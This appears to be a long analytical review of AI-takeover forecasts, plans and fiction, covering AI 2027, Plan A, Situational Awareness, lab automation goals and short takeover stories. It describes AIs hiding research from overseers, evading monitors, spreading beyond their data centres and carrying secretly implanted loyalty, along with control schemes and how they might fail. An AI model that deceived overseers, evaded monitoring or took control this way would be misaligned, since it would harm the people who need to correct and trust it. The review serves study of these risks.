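The committee first locks the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, which forces them to message one another in English. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, multiplying its expertise by five. The team isolates older versions of Agent-4 and questions each one about its research. The versions can't agree on a story and contradict one another. The team learns that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries that it planned to use to make its successor loyal to itself, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

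The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, and OpenBrain avoids training this reasoning to look good. Safer-1 is much less useful than Agent-4, with a multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70 then. It is also misaligned, but people can read its plans, so it can't plot much without being noticed. Researchers try many training methods on it and compare what the resulting models think with the Spec. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. A superintelligent model, Safer-4, follows in April.

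The slowdown sets OpenBrain back about three months and delays superintelligence by about four, but it doesn't return the research to people. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because human researchers can hardly keep up without help by then. By April, almost a million AIs are doing research at 40 times human speed, the human alignment team can't follow them, and AIs have written most of the safety case for Safer-4. For a few critical months, people can again read the AIs' reasoning, and they use this to choose which AIs will do the rest of the work.

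The race ending of AI 2027 was written first because it seemed most plausible. The more hopeful ending took several attempts. It had to begin from roughly the same premises, with Agent-4 already misaligned, the company dependent on it, a rival close behind and power concentrated in a few hands. From there, a good outcome requires many things to go right. Agent-4 must fail to prevent its own isolation, the researchers must find a training method that works within a few months, and the team must be right about a safety case that it did not write.

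Perfect alignment does not settle whose orders an AI should follow. In the slowdown ending, the government merges OpenBrain's American competitors into the project, and a small committee of executives and officials gains control of the superintelligence. Some members have considered seizing power for themselves. The ending is happy partly because the committee uses its power fairly well. AI 2027 does not recommend many of the choices made in either branch, and it presents the slowdown as the most likely way for people to remain in control from such a bad starting point.

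AI Futures Project's later scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revisits the same moment, but departs from the slowdown ending's account of how OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. It gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors that are only one month behind. With rivals that close, a three-month delay would be much harder to defend in a committee.

### AI 2040, the same group's recommendation

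In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding this situation. The group recommends a course of action for governments, called Plan A, and stresses that it is not a prediction. In the plan's timeline, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisions by the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

Plan A would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI R&D, such as OpenBrain's in 2027. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, this would keep progress at something closer to its historical pace. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control if developers keep racing, because progress would be too fast and the AIs' work too complex to understand.

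Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as a co-author this time, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries find almost all of the world's AI chips, move them into data centres that both can inspect, and agree on a limit to how capable any model may be. Existing companies keep training and selling models below the limit, which the two governments raise together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the most brilliant people.

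AIs therefore still take over a great deal of research in this scenario, including most alignment work. They spend years making AI trustworthy and do far more of this work than human researchers could, while the limit stops anyone from using them to build a superintelligence straight away. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain tries to make AI trustworthy and build a superintelligence within the same few months.

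The AIs doing the alignment research may not be trustworthy themselves, which Alexander calls a bootstrapping problem. Plan A relies mainly on containing them. They work in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and refer anything suspicious to people. Developers also keep the AIs' chains of thought readable, since without a race they have little reason to give that up. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops at a lower level of capability. The first research task is to make the AIs reliable enough that people can trust their work on harder problems.

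A second handover comes around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned. People give the AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while elected and other leaders continue to make everyday policy. Alexander has the AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon afterwards, but only to keep the story moving. He thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure of doing it safely, people should let them wait.

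AI 2027 opposes a permanent pause because the agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have, and because better chips and algorithms would eventually make dangerous models cheap enough to train in secret. It assumes that about 1.5% of existing chips escape the inspectors, and calculates that a hidden project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A country that thought many more chips had escaped would have a strong reason to leave the agreement early.

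Plan A's largest assumption is political. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that America makes only good decisions in the scenario, although Plan A tries to have other countries act in their own interests. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that an American government frightened enough to make such a deal might instead take over the AI companies, and said they could not find this possibility in the scenario.

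## Situational Awareness and the developers' own plans: a fast handover that people supervise

Plan A depends on a deal between America and China. Two years earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner had called hopes for an international safety treaty fanciful, because either side could gain a decisive lead by breaking it. Aschenbrenner had worked on Superalignment, an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his account that he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and that the company regarded this as a leak. In June he published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series of essays.

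Situational Awareness forecasts a handover about as fast as the one in AI 2027 but is more hopeful about the outcome. In it, people stay in charge by making the first automated researchers trustworthy and then having them work on the safety of their successors, under government control. OpenAI proposed using automated researchers this way in 2023 and still hopes to.

### Counting to 100 million researchers

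Aschenbrenner defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he finds it "strikingly plausible" that one will exist by 2027. He reaches this forecast by counting tenfold increases in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from a tenth of the computing power counts as much as having ten times as many chips. By his figures, computing power and efficiency each grow about 3.2-fold a year, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. His best guess for the four years after GPT-4 is higher, about 100,000-fold, within a range of 1,000-fold to a million-fold.

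Effective compute grew by a similar amount between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. Aschenbrenner likens the resulting improvement in the models to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student, and argues that another improvement that large would probably produce models that outperform experts. He also expects gains from "unhobbling", which means removing limitations that stop a model from using abilities it already has. For example, a chatbot becomes much more like a colleague if it can use a computer and work on one problem for weeks.

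The comparison with schoolchildren is the loosest part of the argument. GPT-4 could pass school exams and still lose track of a long project, so its exam results are a poor guide to when a model could run research. Aschenbrenner admits that the error bars are large, because developers might run out of training data or models might remain expert chatbots. Kannegieter (2024) argued in Lawfare that the essays' AGI timelines rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

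Aschenbrenner expects progress to be several times slower after the early 2030s, because a company can hardly spend much more than $1 trillion on one computing cluster, and chip designers can only specialise their chips for AI once. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he thinks it could be a long way off.

Once a developer has built one automated researcher, it can run many copies. Aschenbrenner estimates how many from the price of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. He assumes that companies will have tens of millions of chips by 2027, each costing about $1 an hour. At 3 cents per 1,000 tokens, a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens, so 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens an hour would equal the thinking of about 170 million people, which he rounds up to 200 million. If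 half the chips go to experiments, the other half can run about 100 million automated researchers day and night.

He also has to assume that each token from a 2027 model would cost about as much as one from GPT-4, even though the model would be much bigger. He reasons that the cost of running a model grows with the square root of the effective compute used to train it, so a 10,000-fold increase would make each token 100 times more expensive. But two of the four tenfold steps in that increase come from better algorithms, which could make each token 100 times cheaper and offset the rise. He notes that improvements in training don't always make a model cheaper to run.

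Changing any of these guesses changes the estimate proportionally. If research took 1,000 tokens a minute instead of 100, there would be 10 million automated researchers, still far more than the few hundred people he counts at a leading developer. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and AI labour would still be plentiful. But he assumes that every copy is as good as a human researcher, so the estimate doesn't measure the quality of that labour.

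Aschenbrenner also predicts 100 million researchers that each work at 100 times human speed. By an estimate he takes from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, a developer can trade *k*³ copies for one that runs *k*² times faster. With *k* = 5, the developer gives up 125 copies for one that is 25 times faster, and total output falls to a fifth. Getting 100 million copies to work at 100 times human speed would therefore take about 100 times more output from the same chips. He expects the automated researchers to find these efficiency gains early on, much as people took about a year to make a model that was ten times faster than the original GPT-4 and about as good at reasoning.

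Algorithms become about 100,000 times more efficient in a decade at the current rate. To achieve this in one year, the automated researchers would need to make progress 10 times faster. Aschenbrenner considers this conservative, because research effort would grow about a millionfold. Even if each tenfold increase in effort made progress only 47% faster, six such increases would make it 10 times faster. But if something else limits the pace, such as the supply of chips, extra effort might stop helping, and a millionfold increase might achieve much less.

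### His replies on compute, the last tasks and harder ideas

Aschenbrenner agrees that experiment compute is the most important bottleneck, since all the automated researchers would have to share the same chips. He argues that they could get ten times as much out of each chip as people do, but he doesn't expect research to go a million times faster.

Small experiments would save compute. Researchers usually test an idea on small models and extrapolate from the results, and the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took eight chips and a few days to train. By 2027 a small experiment might mean training a model as good as GPT-4, which Aschenbrenner calculates a developer could do 100,000 times a year. More careful work would also save compute. Colleagues at AI companies told him that most projects would need only a third to a tenth as much if researchers avoided trivial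 bugs and ran only the most informative experiments. He also expects the automated researchers to predict many results without running anything, as a senior researcher at one developer could do for the experiments an intern spent months suggesting.

These are reasonable ways to save compute, but they overlap. A researcher who can predict most results already runs fewer experiments, so the savings don't simply multiply. The figure of three to ten is also an informal estimate from colleagues.

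The counterargument that Aschenbrenner finds most compelling comes from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics do machine learning research, but about a thousand people inside the companies make most of the advances in the best models. Bradbury thinks this is because academics don't have enough compute. If he is right, adding researchers without adding chips wouldn't help much.

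Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand of these academics are comparable to company researchers, and that most of the field worked on other topics until recently. Those who do study language models don't know how the companies train their best ones. He also cites a rumour that Google DeepMind has far more experiment compute than OpenAI, although its algorithms don't seem to be improving much faster. These points weaken Bradbury's comparison, since academics lack more than chips, but they don't establish that AI labour could use a fixed supply of chips ten times better.

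Training the next big model takes months, however good the ideas are. Aschenbrenner suggests that a developer would do this only a handful of times during the intelligence explosion, or could give up one of its five tenfold efficiency gains to finish a training run in days. If it trained only a few models, each could be far more capable than the last, and people would have fewer chances to notice problems while they were still small.

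Economists object that the tasks left to people would soon limit the pace, as in Amdahl's law. Aschenbrenner accepts this for the economy as a whole, but thinks AI research is a narrow enough job to automate completely. He describes the job as reading papers, having ideas, testing them and interpreting the results. Some of the field's most important ideas were very simple, such as adding a layer's input back to its output.

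He still expects the last tenth of the job to take longer, so he offers a slower timetable. In it, automated engineers with blind spots speed up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. A year later, AI does more than 90% of the research, and progress is at least three times faster. The speedup reaches tenfold in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence follows. Amdahl's law limits the speedup from 90% automation to tenfold, so a threefold estimate leaves plenty of room for delays. The jump from 90% to 100% is harder to justify. He expects another generation of models, or the removal of some obvious limitation, to close the gap within a few years. This is plausible if the remaining tasks are like those AI has already learned, but much less so if they depend on a kind of judgement that current training doesn't teach.

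Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If better algorithms make automated researchers ten times cheaper to run, a developer can afford ten times as many. Progress then accelerates if the next tenfold improvement is less than ten times as hard to find, because it arrives sooner than the last one did, and slows down if it is more than ten times as hard.

Aschenbrenner uses recent history to estimate whether each improvement in algorithms would supply enough automated research effort to produce the next. Over four years, algorithms became about 100 times more efficient, while research effort at a leading developer grew perhaps tenfold. Another 100-fold improvement would therefore supply 100 times more automated effort, when the next one needs only about ten times more. But this calculation attributes all of the progress to the researchers. By his own figures,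 computing power also grew about a hundredfold in four years, and he treats compute for experiments as the other main input to research. If the extra experiments produced much of the progress, adding researchers without adding compute would achieve less than the calculation implies.

His second reply is that going from hundreds of researchers to 100 million is such a large one-time boost that it could produce several tenfold gains even if progress slowed afterwards. This, too, depends on how much the researchers can do with their chips. He thinks an overnight intelligence explosion is implausible. He expects the step from full automation of AI research to vastly superhuman AI to take about a year, though it could take a few months or a few years.

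### Using the first automated researchers to align the next ones

Training a model on people's ratings, as Magma does in Cotra's story, works only if the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Aschenbrenner imagines a model that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A rater could not tell whether the code contained a back door.

OpenAI had described the same problem in *Introducing Superalignment*, its July 2023 announcement of the Superalignment team. The company admitted it didn't know how to control a superintelligent AI. It aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of compute to scale up the work and align superintelligence step by step. Before relying on such a system, the team would have to find a way to train it, check its behaviour and stress-test the whole process. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led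 the team and gave themselves four years.

AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarises the plan as building a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem. People would then only have to align a system roughly as capable as themselves, and its successors would work on aligning anything smarter.

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it. The plan therefore didn't get the test that OpenAI had announced. Later versions of the plan also rely on developers giving safety work a large share of their compute when other researchers would badly want it.

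In Aschenbrenner's version, supervision is harder from the start because the first automated researchers will already be superhuman in some ways. AI abilities are uneven, so by the time a model can do the research task it is worst at, it will be far better than people at others, such as coding. He compares supervising these models to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a PhD. With a true superintelligence, the supervisor would be more like a first-grader.

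He hopes to close the smaller gap with several partial methods. Judging work is usually easier than doing it, and an AI assistant can direct a person to the one suspicious line in a million. Good behaviour might also carry over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Aschenbrenner and his colleagues at OpenAI studied this by having a small model supervise a larger one, and found that this closed some, but not all, of the gap between them. Researchers could also build lie detectors that use a model's internal activity, and read its chain of thought. He expects models to stop reasoning in readable text by the end of the intelligence explosion, so people would have to establish trust before they lost this check.

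If the methods work, millions of automated researchers would take over the alignment of more capable systems. *Situational Awareness* also proposes containment in case they don't. The models would run on computers with no outside connection, while weaker but more trusted models monitored them. This might use as much compute as the research itself. Developers would also delay using the training methods most likely to give a model long-term goals of its own.

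These plans work only if people can tell whether the first automated researchers are trustworthy. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains why this is difficult. If people can read a record of what a model did and judge it correctly, they can find a fault, fix it and check again. They can't reliably judge the work of a system smarter than they are, because they may not know what a correct answer looks like.

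People must also be able to check the research that the models produce. As with Agent-3 in AI 2027, better results on honesty tests might only mean that a model had learned to pass them. Aschenbrenner worries that automated alignment research could fall behind other AI research because it has fewer measures that people can trust.

That trust then has to hold for each new generation of models. Aschenbrenner wants extremely high confidence before each tenfold increase in effective compute. If there are five such steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 77%. At 99% for each step, it is 95%. Later models might repair earlier mistakes, which would improve these odds, but a misaligned model might hide its mistakes from whoever supervises its successors.

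Someone also has to be willing to stop when the evidence is unclear. Aschenbrenner describes a team that catches a model misbehaving in a test and adjusts its training until the problem seems to go away. The automated researchers report that everything looks good, and China is close behind. Whether to stop at that point is much the same decision that divides OpenBrain's committee in AI 2027.

Aschenbrenner is optimistic that people can solve the technical problem, and thinks his plan has a reasonable chance of working for the first automated researchers. He is much less confident about the systems that follow, and writes that "we're counting way too much on luck". The evidence since then is inconclusive. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike as saying that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

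### The Project

Aschenbrenner doesn't believe a start-up could manage an intelligence explosion. He expects the American government to take charge by 2027 or 2028 through what he calls the Project, modelled loosely on the Manhattan Project. The leading companies could merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so the government might not employ the researchers directly. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, accept constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave.

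One reason is that Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them. He also worries about the power of chief executives. Once AI has replaced most of a company's staff, an executive who wanted to use superintelligence to overthrow the government wouldn't need employees' cooperation. He would rather rely on courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders than on a company's board. He suggests that the Senate confirm the Project's key officials.

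He also wants America to have a large enough lead to slow down when necessary. A two-year lead would let it delay for six months during the intelligence explosion to make its systems safer, while a two-month lead would leave almost no time to spare. Once China and other rivals can see that they have lost, he wants America to offer them a share of the benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects.

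The safety plan therefore depends on America staying well ahead, but a huge American project would give China a strong reason to speed up. Aschenbrenner isn't sure the government would do the job well. He presents the Project mainly as a prediction and argues that leaving superintelligence to start-ups would be worse.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan

In October 2025, OpenAI's leaders set two dates for automating research. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the intern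 as something like an extra layer of workers around the human researchers, who decide what needs doing.

The goal for March 2028 is less precise. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision and makes progress on both deep learning and alignment. Its announcement doesn't specify how much of the research the system should do or how long it should work without help, so people could easily disagree about whether OpenAI has met the goal. If the system also set its own research questions, the staff would have handed over part of a job that OpenAI now reserves for people.

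OpenAI separates this goal from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Like the Superalignment team, it hopes that automated researchers will help solve alignment, but it doesn't yet know how to reach recursive self-improvement safely. It adds that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily make rapid self-improvement a good idea, and that it will slow down or stop if it can't make a system safe enough.

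Anthropic has published scenarios instead of a target date. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic consider a future in which progress levels off. This could happen if good research judgement requires a new idea that more data and compute can't supply, or if chips and electricity run short. They think a plateau is unlikely, because none of the abilities Anthropic measures has stopped improving so far.

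They think the evidence suggests that AI will do most of the development while people choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. People could still slow the work down, as Anthropic's staff already struggle to review code as fast as its model Claude can write it.

Favaro and Clark also find it plausible that AI systems will build their successors without people. The pace would then depend on the supply of compute and the discovery of better algorithms, while people mostly oversaw and checked a "virtual lab" of AI researchers. Favaro and Clark are least certain about alignment in this future. The models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they find none. But rare faults in today's models could also grow more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose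 control. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that people might be unable to build the tools needed to tell which was happening. A plan like Aschenbrenner's would then fail at its first step.

Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in May that, by the end of 2028, it was more likely than not that someone could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and it would do so completely autonomously. The forecast doesn't specify how much better the new version would be or how long the work would take. It would be correct even if an AI took a year to produce a slightly better model, which would be much slower than Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in a year.

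### Speed, secrecy and authority

The dates are fairly close together. Aschenbrenner's slower timetable reaches a multiplier of 10 in 2028 or 2029, OpenAI wants its automated researcher by March 2028, and Clark's forecast runs to the end of 2028. The companies are more cautious about what happens next. OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as coding or the number of experiments, because compute and the tasks hardest to automate will limit it. Anthropic expects similar delays outside the company, since even a very intelligent system can't find out what a drug does over decades of use without waiting.

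Aschenbrenner wants far more secrecy than the companies practise. In the Project, researchers work at a guarded site and keep their algorithms from the rest of the world. OpenAI argues that the public needs to know how AI is changing research inside the companies, and wants governments to require developers to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has released internal data for the same purpose. A company can publish such information while guarding its models and algorithms, so the two approaches are partly compatible. But both companies choose what to publish, and OpenAI says it will continue to protect proprietary information.

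The sharpest disagreement is over who should decide whether to proceed. Aschenbrenner wants officials to treat approving the next superintelligence as seriously as launching a military operation. OpenAI writes that decisions about rapid self-improvement should depend on informed democratic choices, and Anthropic expects it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* interprets Anthropic's essay as a call for international arms control. Aschenbrenner thinks such arms control would be unstable unless America had clearly won the race. The companies' own managers will judge whether their safeguards are good enough until a law or treaty gives that decision to someone else.

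Everyone who published these plans has a commercial interest in how people receive them. Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays, according to The New Atlantis. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, when it published *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI sells the kind of coding agents it describes as useful. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a critical commentary on Anthropic's essay, says that science-fiction scenarios can be effective for frightening people or persuading them to hand over money.

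Commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt some of these claims than others. Aschenbrenner built his estimate of 100 million researchers from public prices and stated guesses, so readers can replace any number they find implausible. They can't check OpenAI's finding that it has reached its own research goal, because the evidence comes from private records of its employees' work. The companies' admissions that they might lose control are harder to explain as salesmanship, although a warning about how powerful a product will become can also serve as advertising.

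## Short takeover stories set inside AI laboratories, 2024–2025

Aschenbrenner worried that a chief executive whose company ran mostly on AI could try to overthrow the government without help from employees. In October 2025 Alex Kastner wrote a story about such an executive, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which the AI Futures Project published. Two other stories from 2025 also feature developers whose models do most of their research. In *AI 2025 - Last Shipmas*, a satire by Simon Lermen, an AI kills almost everyone. In Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, nobody seizes power, but people gradually stop making decisions that matter.

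All three work mainly as cautionary stories. Lermen is joking much of the time and makes no forecast. Laine comes closest to forecasting, since he deliberately makes specific guesses about each period instead of describing broad trends. Kastner explores a takeover by a chief executive for the sake of completeness. He borrows AI 2027's dates to make the story concrete, but expects its main dynamics to hold on other timetables.

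### How the research changes hands

In Lermen's story, OpenAI announces on Christmas Eve 2025 that it has fully automated its AI R&D. Its agents select training data, tune parameters and improve the exercises that models train on, all to raise scores on evaluations, much as human researchers do. Within days, ten other developers rush to build their own versions. xAI takes the lead because it has the largest data centre and spends no time on safety precautions. Progress speeds up noticeably but doesn't explode immediately, because the agents don't understand the work much better than human engineers do.

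Laine spreads the same transfer over about five years. In his story, Anthropic's researchers and engineers begin managing teams of AI "interns" in mid-2025, then spend six months giving them feedback that becomes training data. The company estimates that its models raise productivity by 25% in 2025 and by 60% in mid-2026. By 2027, AIs do nearly all the engineering and much of the detailed thinking in research on how models work internally. A year later, Anthropic has AI researchers that are vastly superhuman at any short task. They don't set off an intelligence explosion, because they have to wait for expensive experiments and their research taste isn't vastly better than people's.

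In Laine's story, OpenAI believes less in self-improvement and concentrates on products, but by 2030 it has dismissed almost all its employees. Earlier models could not fully replace its engineers because they lacked the engineers' unwritten knowledge of the company's work, which the latest model can quickly infer.

Kastner's story begins in July 2027, when Agent-3 already runs most of the research at OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027. Copies of Agent-2 and Agent-3 also do much of the supervision, watching the development process and alerting people on the security and alignment teams when something looks suspicious. OpenBrain set up these monitors mainly to catch spies and hackers, and secondarily to catch misbehaving AIs. They were not designed with the chief executive in mind, and he has the authority to interfere with them.

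In these stories, competition leads companies to delegate more work to AI and check it less. The developers in Lermen's story rush to automate because their rivals have. In Laine's story, Anthropic first uses its most capable model under strict controls, then loosens them as the model continues to seem safe and pressure grows to sell it at a competitive price. OpenBrain, the company in Kastner's story, never makes security a top priority because people fear it would slow progress. In Mukobi's story, a company weakens its precautions even though no one there wants a disaster.

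### What the staff see

In Lermen's story, researchers at xAI mostly watch how heavily the agents use the company's chips and how fast their evaluation scores rise. An exhausted engineer has accidentally restored old code and instructions from when xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Research agents with this personality are unusually determined and coherent, so an automatic process that selects the best research agents keeps only them. On the researchers' screens, this would look like success.

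Something similar happens at OpenAI, where 10,000 agents are working on the next generation of models. One of them makes a breakthrough and creates a new kind of AI, which takes a tenth of the company's computing power without the monitoring system detecting it. Another powerful agent then deletes the new AI. The staff see "steady but not explosive progress" and miss both the takeover attempt and its failure, since neither has much effect on the numbers they watch.

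Laine's researchers look much harder, but their findings are difficult to interpret. They often catch models scheming, though only in artificial tests or messy situations where it isn't clear what the model should have done. The models' chains of thought become harder to read in 2026 and 2027, as training rewards shorthand that works better than English. Anthropic and several academic groups find ways to keep the text readable, but these make the models perform worse. Some of Anthropic's staff are satisfied with the evidence that their model is safe, while others expect serious trouble at any moment.

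In Kastner's story, the deception comes from OpenBrain's management. The chief executive discusses his plan with a private copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of the conversation. He then uses his position and an invented investigation into spies to get some of the checks suspended. While they are off, copies of Agent-3 alter the training of the next model, Agent-4, so that it will secretly serve him. To everyone else, Agent-4 appears to follow the Spec, OpenBrain's rules for its AIs.

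Later, rival chief executives demand that their own AIs examine OpenBrain's model. The AIs find nothing, because the model is by then much more capable than they are. The rivals remain suspicious, and their warning is correct, but officials attribute it to envy. The rivals are in fact envious, which makes the warning easier to dismiss.

The people in these stories have good measures of their models' abilities but poor measures of the models' goals. As with Cotra's Alex, good results don't distinguish a loyal model from a disloyal one, at least while good research helps the disloyal model's plans. High scores are therefore a reason to delegate more work, but little evidence about whether doing so is safe. Better monitoring would help only if it measured something that differed between loyal and disloyal models, and if whoever saw the result could act on it.

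### When people's authority ends

In Lermen's story, the staff lose control of the MechaHitler agents within days. The agents have unrestricted internet access and spread to other data centres before anyone realises. Gunmen who are angry that OpenAI has deleted their AI girlfriends then kill many of its leaders and board members. Research at OpenAI continues almost as before, because agents do most of it. This satirical episode is partly a grim joke, but it also illustrates that a company's leaders can stop mattering to its research while they still hold their jobs.

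Employees at a biotechnology start-up eventually overhear the AI planning to kill people and warn the public. Officials have the information they need and could still act, but they relax the rules instead because they see the start-up's work as a way to compete with China.

In Kastner's story, the decisive step is a change to the training in August 2027. The government then takes over supervision through a committee that votes on the company's decisions and removes the chief executive's special access. Formally, he loses much of his power, but Agent-4 advises the committee on his behalf, scares off members who want more control for themselves, and passes its secret loyalty to him on to its successor. By the end, he secretly controls the government without needing to stage a coup.

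In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI deceives a similar committee for its own purposes. Kastner points out that the two cases look almost identical from the outside. Even the chief executive can't inspect the AI's goals, so he could believe it was loyal to him until it turned on him. Kastner hopes this risk might deter anyone tempted by such a plan.

In Laine's story, people lose control gradually. Around 2030, they still make real strategic decisions about companies and research, but they delegate more each year. Many office workers spend a few hours a day checking on their AIs and approving decisions that the law requires a person to approve. The European Union has made human involvement compulsory for many tasks, but companies admit privately that people aren't really involved. By 2040, AIs make effectively all the important decisions. The owners could in theory stop this, but they no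 longer understand what is happening and see their wealth and power rising, so they have no reason to.

The AIs in Laine's story mostly do what people ask. People still lose their influence because competition between many obedient AIs determines the overall result, and whatever grows fastest comes to dominate. One reader objected that growing a little faster usually brings only a little advantage, and that many values are compatible with fast growth. Laine called this a good point, but replied that more intelligence should also make competition tighter, leaving less to spare for anything that doesn't help a competitor grow. He found it plausible that the far future could bring either relentless competition or one set of arrangements locked in permanently. The reader answered that even under fierce competition, preserving values would take only a negligible share of an AI economy's resources.

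These endings call for different remedies. Kastner wants outsiders to know what happens inside AI companies, and he wants tamper-proof oversight of every employee, including the chief executive. He also wants powerful models used inside a company to follow its published rules, and would prefer that no single person or AI understood the whole security system. He thinks these measures would be much easier than preventing misalignment. But they would do little in Laine's story, where people lose control without anyone breaking into a training run. The xAI in Lermen's story has almost no safety measures, so the story is a poor test of whether careful supervision would have worked.

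### Fiction as evidence

Nearly all the research in these stories happens before the disaster and helps to cause it. The story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) is an exception. Its fictional company, Galvanic, gives a new model called Sable a large set of maths problems, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the notes to a video version. Sable escapes and eventually kills everyone. Galvanic doesn't hand over its research to AI, so the story reveals little about such a handover. But Yudkowsky and Soares explain many of their choices on the book's website, and their explanations help in judging what any such story can prove.

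*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the book's version of events was meant to be "especially slow and comprehensible". Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the book could have skipped almost straight to a superintelligence. The piece describes this as entirely plausible but says that going so fast would have made the story feel less plausible. It also says that real events can be too strange for fiction. Readers would hardly have believed in a company that won a defence contract while its chatbot was identifying as Adolf Hitler, yet something very like this happened with xAI and Grok. Lermen built his plot on the same episode.

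A story's believability is therefore a poor guide to its likelihood. Adding details can make a story more convincing, but each detail that has to be true makes it less probable. Kastner's plot requires that developers succeed in giving AIs the goals they intend, that they remain bad at checking what those goals are, that one company is well ahead, and that its chief executive wants power. If each of these four conditions had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 24%. Kastner acknowledges a tension between the first two, since developers who can't tell what goals an AI has may struggle to give it the right ones.

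Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AIs don't themselves take over. If the chance of an AI takeover were 50%, the overall range would be 1% to 10%. These are guesses, and Kastner's story doesn't help determine whether 2% or 20% is closer to the truth. The estimates cover every way a chief executive might succeed, so the particular path in the story must be less likely.

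Some people inside the industry appear to have considered this danger. Court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman include an email in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the company's goal was partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He objected to a structure that would let one person become a dictator. The email supports Kastner's choice of subject, but it doesn't show that any chief executive would act like the one in his story.

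A coherent path to disaster can give a security team good reason to review its defences. Kastner identifies a specific weakness, monitors that watch for spies and misbehaving AIs but can't stop the person in charge. A company can check for this weakness and fix it without first deciding how likely a coup is.

The author also controls whether the defences work. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares gave the company AI supervisors and traps so that readers wouldn't attribute Sable's success to a cynical view of AI companies. They expect real companies to make more blunders. Making the company careful strengthens the story, but its failure isn't evidence that those precautions would fail in reality, because Yudkowsky and Soares decided the result rather than running an experiment that could surprise them.

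Laine's story has a similar gap in explaining its good outcome. By 2027, his researchers know how to train a model to let people change its goals. One reader thought this important if true, but objected that models might soon recognise the tests used to develop the method, so passing them would prove little. Another asked whether Laine was simply declaring the problem solved, and the first reader agreed that he was. Laine's later account of obedient AIs depends on this unexplained step, just as Harris's 2021 story depended on the one between a supervised training run and the end of the world.

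Detail makes a story more persuasive but also easier to criticise. A reader with a different model of AI progress calculated that Laine's AI researchers of 2027 and 2028 would produce a superintelligence in less than a year. Laine replied that he hadn't meant progress to slow down. In his story, AIs do research at unprecedented speed but sometimes need expensive experiments, and people rarely notice the gains because raw intelligence no longer limits much of what they do. The exchange leaves open two questions that evidence could help answer: how much experiments slow research, and how much a more intelligent system can achieve in the physical world.

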